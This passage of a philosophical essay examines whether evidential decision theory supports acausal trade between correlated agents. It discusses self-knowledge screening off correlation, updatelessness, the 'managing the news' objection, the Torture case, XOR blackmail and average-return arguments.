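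For example, suppose there is a 64 percent chance that her partner is an exact copy, and otherwise he complies with probability 0.5 whatever she does. Then d is 0.64 and complying is worth 1.46, as before. A test that shows whether he is a copy will change d to 1 or 0, so the expected value of d remains 0.64. If she complies only when he is a copy, her expected payoff is 1.82 before the cost of the test. The test is useful because it lets her avoid complying when her compliance would be no evidence of his.

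The result does not apply to the shared disposition, which is not independent of her act. The probability that it is cooperative is 0.8 higher if she complies than if she refuses, and the probability that her partner complies is 0.8 higher if it is cooperative than if it is not. The part of d that comes from what her act reveals about the disposition is therefore

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

This is all of d, so nothing remains once she knows the disposition.

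Evidence about what someone has chosen has the same effect. Finnveden imagines Alice estimating how strongly Carol's choice is evidence about Alice's own. If Alice takes her own choice into account, the probability that she complies is 1 if she chose to comply and 0 if she refused, whatever Carol does. Either way, d is zero, and Alice loses her reason to help Carol.

Finnveden suggests that, given the assumption, Alice can safely use any evidence that her own act did not cause. This advice depends on the assumption. A shared disposition exists before either party acts, so neither act causes it, yet learning about it removes the correlation. Whether evidence is safe to use depends on its independence from the relevant act, not on its timing.

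### Deciding from a less informed standpoint

Oesterheld proposes that an agent who learns something should choose the act she would have committed herself to before learning it. This is meant to let her use the information without losing cooperation that knowing it would otherwise destroy.

His example is known as *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once she has seen tails, paying just costs her $100, so she refuses if she follows EDT. She pays if she decides as she would have before the toss.

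Oesterheld calls this feature of a decision theory *updatelessness*. An updateless agent still uses what she learns. Before biting into an apple, she would want to commit to eating it if it tasted good and throwing it away if it tasted foul, so she does that. She would also cooperate after hearing the postal clerk's prediction, because she would have wanted to commit to cooperating before he spoke.

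The same reasoning could preserve a deal despite self-knowledge. Before the agent learns which disposition she shares with her partner, she should comply according to EDT. She would also have wanted to commit to complying, if the commitment were as good a sign of his compliance as the act itself. An updateless agent therefore complies even after learning that her disposition is cooperative, although she now expects to gain 1 by refusing. She need not comply if she learns that her partner does not exist, provided her act was no evidence of whether he exists, because she could have included this exception in her commitment.

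This goes beyond EDT as the earlier argument used it, since EDT evaluates acts given everything the agent now knows. Oesterheld argues that an agent who had reasoned correctly about self-modification all along would already have adopted a general policy of deciding this way, without having to foresee each problem. He mentions attempts to justify updatelessness for agents who made no earlier commitment, but considers them more complicated and less well established.

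Finnveden's work suggests that an EDT agent would not adopt the most natural form of updatelessness. Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a prisoner's dilemma in which paying $1 gives the other party $10. The successor can be one that always defects, or an updateless one that judges acts by its creator's original probabilities. Two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks Bob has a 50 percent chance of choosing the updateless successor, but that her own choice is no evidence about his choice or what his successor will do.

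An updateless successor of Alice's would pay the $1 because the expected benefit is $5. But Alice does better by choosing the successor that defects, since this saves her the dollar without lowering what she expects from Bob's side. Finnveden concludes that when an EDT agent chooses her successors, she wants them to help those she is correlated with at that time. An agent who knows her shared disposition before she first considers a commitment may therefore have no evidential reason to make it.

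## The objection that evidential reasoning manages the news

If the defenses based on self-knowledge succeed, an agent's choice gives her no evidence about her partner. A different objection is that even if her choice does give her such evidence, this is no reason to comply. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) objected that Jeffrey's theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters the agent does not control, and that it "commends the ostrich as rational".

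The size of d doesn't matter to this objection. Even if the agent were certain that her partner was an exact copy of her, complying would only give her evidence of what he does, and in Lewis's view she would be giving up a unit to get good news.

Simple examples make the charge attractive. Fusco (2023) points out in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that owning a Rolex rather than a Timex is evidence that I am rich, but buying a Rolex makes me poorer. In *An odd decision theory*, Pruss (2025) gives a version of the smoking lesion in which a deadly gene makes people very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream, and calls it silly to avoid that flavour for this reason.

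The tickle defense applies to both examples. A shopper usually knows her bank balance before she buys a watch, and someone choosing ice cream can usually tell which flavour attracts her. A fair test of Lewis's charge requires a case in which the correlation remains despite such self-knowledge.

### What counts as managing the news

Ahmed (2021) notes in *Evidential Decision Theory* that a decision theory could be ostrich-like in several senses. Some of these senses apply to every standard theory, and others don't apply even to EDT. Ahmed prefers to call a theory ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful.

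EDT does not recommend such pills. Suppose the agent in the 1-for-3 deal could take one that made her certain her partner will pay. EDT values the pill using her current probabilities, conditional on her taking it, not the ones she would have afterwards. If taking it is no evidence about her partner, it doesn't change her expected payoff, so it is worth nothing to her apart from any peace of mind.

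EDT can, however, recommend paying to avoid information. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes regardless, and that a reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't look, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it. EDT therefore recommends paying the $1.

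Something similar can happen in the deal with a shared disposition. If both parties learn their disposition, both refuse and get nothing, but if neither does, each can expect 1.46 from complying. An agent who is sure that her partner will make the same choice about learning it should be willing to give up almost 1.46 to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard this kind of avoidance as the worst problem for EDT, because the agent is protecting herself from a later choice she already expects to be bad.

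Lewis objects to choosing acts for what they indicate about things they do not influence. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news* (2020), Gallow narrows this objection by distinguishing news that the world is good from news that the act itself is in a position to make the world better. Gallow thinks only the second kind should count in the act's favour.

Paying in the 1-for-3 deal brings only the first kind of news. It suggests that the partner pays, but it leaves the agent 1 unit worse off whether or not the partner pays. The joint project is different because it is worthless unless both parties contribute, so evidence that the partner contributes is also evidence that the agent's own unit will complete it. Even a causalist can therefore treat some evidence about a partner as relevant, though not in deals where refusing dominates.

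### The Torture case

Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing is not a clear mistake. Some theories also recommend one-boxing for reasons that have nothing to do with good news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory, FDT, that tells an agent to ask what would happen if the procedure she uses to decide had a different output. An accurate predictor has in effect worked through the same procedure, so its prediction would have been different too. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory tells her to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning of her life, before anyone made predictions about her.

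The smoking lesion is not a much better test. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon it, because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. It also requires her to live among people who decide differently, since in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation.

Isaacs and Levinstein's own case, *Torture*, involves no predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds. In each round a light flashes, red for tails and green for heads, and it is right nine times in ten. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will be red whatever the coin showed. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He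 now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

If he doesn't pay, he can be sure that he never pays, so the light is honest and his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he can be sure that he also pays in the other round if he sees red there. If he sees red in both rounds, the second flash gives him no new information and the probability is 0.9. If he sees green and then red, the two honest signals cancel out and the probability is 0.5. Unless he is certain that this is the first round, his overall probability if he pays is between 0.5 and 0.9, so he should pay according to EDT.

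Imagining a thousand captives who never pay and a thousand who always do shows where the improvement comes from:

| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Captives who suffer torture | 500 | 500 |
| Red flashes that these captives see | 900 | 945 |
| Red flashes that the other captives see | 100 | 145 |
| Share of red flashes that precede torture | 90% | 87% |

Paying produces 90 extra red flashes, and half of them appear to people who will go free. Each red flash is therefore slightly weaker evidence of torture, but the captors torture as many people as before. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the payers as getting bad news more often in order to dilute it. If John's probability of torture falls from 0.9 to 0.867, as the table suggests, and he would give up $61 to avoid certain torture, EDT recommends paying even if it costs him $2 in all.

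They compare John to a customer of a company that forecasts migraines. For a fee, the company will also send her false alarms at random. If she receives a warning, she will be glad to learn that she paid the fee, because the warning may then be false. But EDT does not recommend paying it beforehand, since her risk of a migraine is the same either way. John's situation differs only in that paying now is evidence that he paid earlier.

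One reply open to the evidentialist is the *Relevance Limiting Thesis*, which holds that learning about one's own place in the world, such as what is happening *now*, should not change one's opinion about what the world is like. On this view, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once. His probability of torture is 0.84 whether he pays or not, so under EDT he should keep his money.

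Most specialists reject the thesis, and Isaacs and Levinstein also alter the case so that the thesis makes no difference. A second coin decides whether the first flash is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John then never has the same experience twice, so seeing a dim red light, for example, rules out every history in which no dim red light appears. The calculation gives 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's advice, but they are sceptical of such requirements because these sometimes forbid every option.

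Some philosophers consider memory loss a failure of rationality, which might excuse EDT. For these philosophers, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest a variant in which John has a twin and both are sure that they will choose alike. One could, for example, put a different twin in each round and let the first twin's payment rig the second twin's light. This brings the case very close to acausal trade. Each twin takes his own payment as evidence that his brother pays, as in a twin prisoner's dilemma, but the only effect his brother's payment can have on him is to spoil a warning.

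Isaacs and Levinstein also say that the tickle defense can't help John, because the relevant correlation is with what he actually chooses and not with any feeling that comes before it. They are right as long as he is certain that his choices match. They add that the case works without certainty, but then the result depends on what he knows about himself. Suppose he already knows that he pays on seeing red, apart from rare lapses that are independent from round to round. Refusing now would give him no evidence about the other round, so he would have no reason to pay. Self-knowledge therefore screens off the correlation in *Torture* under the same conditions as in a deal between copies.

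### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein had earlier used extortion to make a similar point. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher with access to the agent's code, who can predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then sends a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

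- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and the agent will refuse on receiving the message.

The message states this rule but not which of the two is true. An agent that receives it reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So EDT recommends paying, although paying does not prevent a scandal.

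In the better-known version by Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the sender of the letter asks for $1,000. The case is known as *XOR blackmail*, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

A policy of paying is disastrous. The trading agent would get the message whenever there was no scandal, which is 99.6 percent of the time, and its average loss would be

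0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent with a policy of refusing gets the message only when there is a scandal, and loses $0.6 million on average. EDT would recommend committing to refuse if the agent could do so before any message arrived. An agent that couldn't commit would still have reason to block the researcher's messages. EDT gives the bad advice only after the agent has read the message.

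A defender of EDT may reply that self-knowledge solves the problem. An agent that knows it will pay can infer that the researcher predicted payment, and therefore that there is no scandal. Since the prediction has already been made, refusing seems to save $100 million at no risk. But a perfect predictor would have foreseen the refusal too, so conditional on refusing, the agent has to conclude that the researcher predicted refusal and that there is a scandal. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the homeowner therefore pays even if she has perfect self-knowledge and expects to pay. She avoids paying only if she gives paying a probability of zero, which an agent that follows the chicken rule cannot do.

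This answer requires a predictor who foresees even the agent's lapses. Suppose instead that the agent occasionally does the opposite of its policy, at random, and the researcher can predict only the policy. An agent that knows its own policy can then infer from the message whether there is a scandal. There is none if its policy is to pay, and there is one if its policy is to refuse. What it does next gives no further evidence about the scandal, so it has reason to refuse in either case.

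Self-knowledge combined with private noise thus protects an EDT agent from this kind of extortion, but it also destroys a deal between two copies. An evidentialist can't assume that agents know their own policies in blackmail cases but not in trade cases.

### Signals and delivered goods

Acausal trade looks better than either case if we ask what changes when a policy of paying replaces a policy of refusing:

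| Case | If the agent's policy is to pay | If the agent's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| *Torture* | torture in 50% of cases, and some money lost | torture in 50% of cases |
| Blackmail of the trading agent | scandal in 0.4% of cases, average loss $100.2 million | scandal in 0.4% of cases, average loss $0.6 million |
| 1-for-3 deal between exact copies | each receives 3 and gives up 1 | each receives nothing and gives up nothing |

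John's payment changes how often he sees a red light, and the trading agent's payment changes when it gets a message, but neither changes how often the bad event happens. In the acausal deal, each party cares about receiving 3 units, which happens in every pair of compliers and in no pair of refusers. Someone who counted the units in a large number of pairs would find that the compliers had more. To that extent, keeping an acausal deal is unlike avoiding bad news without changing what happens.

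I think this difference is important, but it plays no role in EDT. Under EDT, John should pay and the agent should comply for the same reason, which is that the act raises conditional expected utility. Someone who uses the difference to defend trade relies on more than the fourth premise of the original argument.

FDT does draw the distinction. Under FDT, John should not pay, and the homeowner should refuse because the output of her procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. An agent should also cooperate with a twin, since both of them run the procedure whose output she is considering. But FDT supports trade only with partners whose choices depend on the same procedure. If two strangers' choices are correlated only because they share a temperament, Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably treat the correlation like the lesion's, which they call merely statistical.

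Oesterheld's updatelessness can distinguish the cases in the same way. John would commit not to pay before seeing any light, and the trading agent would commit to refuse before any message arrives. The parties to a deal, however, may have wanted to commit to comply.

Commitments can also be used to argue against acausal trade. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent would want to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, but would have no interest in binding herself to give up smoking. They take this as a sign that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differ. By this test, most acausal deals resemble the smoking lesion, because a commitment would not affect a partner who already exists and is out of causal reach.

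Causalists have a more direct answer to the table. It compares cases in which both parties' policies change together, but each party chooses only her own. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), distinguishes between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions. An agent whose partner complies chooses between 2 and 3, and an agent whose partner refuses chooses between −1 and 0. Compliers usually get the better pair of options and take the worse option in it. On this view, compliers are luckier in their partners but lose one unit by complying.

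The causalist claims only that the agent's choice does not produce the match with the partner's choice. She doesn't need the match to be accidental, so her claim can hold even when the partner is an exact copy, though "luck" is an odd word when a complier is certain to have a complying partner.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers make the same point about Newcomb's problem by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gives the usual answer, that the one-boxers were offered more. It also quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that someone who predicts behaviour well can arrange for irrational people to do better. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

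He then asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor *could* reward irrationality in advance, whatever the true theory of rationality is, and decided that they need not. A predictor might convincingly announce that it will leave the million only for people who make the choice EDT considers irrational. If that choice is two-boxing, then two-boxing becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it and it isn't irrational by EDT's standard. The same contradiction arises if the choice is one-boxing. The result is what Lewis called a standoff, in which an evidentialist can consistently treat foreseeable riches as a mark of rational choice and a causalist can consistently deny that they are.

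His argument also applies to the 1-for-3 deal. If the agent knew that her partner would comply only when she did what EDT forbids, she would have an evidential reason to do it.

In 2012, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price turned the one-boxers' taunt into a more careful argument, which Weatherson (2024) restates in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* They argue that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers get more than two-boxers on average, so CDT commits people to the foreseeably worse option. The parallel argument for a deal between exact copies is that compliers average 2 and refusers average 0.

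Yudkowsky and Soares reject the reply that such problems merely reward irrationality. Newcomb's predictor rewards a predicted act, whatever the reasons behind it, so anyone can qualify by predictably taking one box. A predictor who paid only people who decide by alphabetical order, by contrast, would be rewarding a way of deciding. The reply is weaker still in an acausal deal, where no third party hands out prizes.

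But average returns do not always favour EDT. In *Torture*, the captors torture payers as often as non-payers, and the payers also lose money. Isaacs and Levinstein replace "one-boxing" with "not paying" in Ahmed and Price's argument and conclude that EDT fails by its own defenders' standard.

Wells had already described a two-stage problem in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT. Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is unfair, because the two kinds of agent expect different things of their later selves and so don't face the same problem. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Ahmed. Weatherson disagrees, pointing out that one-boxers and two-boxers also start with different expectations about what is in the opaque box.

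Weatherson offers an example that avoids this dispute. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted her strategy, hears the announcement and tries to guess how the coin landed. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads, player says Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, player says Down** | 0 | 0 |
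| **Tails, player says Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, player says Down** | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, a player who says Down can expect the demon to have foreseen it and to guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says Up, the demon has probably foreseen that she would say Up either way, so it has to guess at random, and she can expect 34. EDT therefore recommends Down. But a player who says Down after tails also reveals how the coin landed when she says Up after heads, so she gets 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up in both cases. The demon then learns nothing about the coin from her answer, and she averages 127.

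The advantage depends on the prize of 400. If that prize were less than 60, followers of EDT would do better on average, even though the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when nobody can win the prize. Weatherson concludes that the argument from average returns compares theories by how well off an agent would be if she had adopted them at the start, while under both EDT and CDT an agent should consider only what is still open to her. Evidentialists therefore can't coherently use that argument.

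This also weakens their appeal to the goods that compliers receive, because that appeal also involves judging a choice by how well people with that policy do. A defender of trade can still make the appeal if her theory evaluates procedures or policies in the first place, as FDT does. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of such theories may use the argument.
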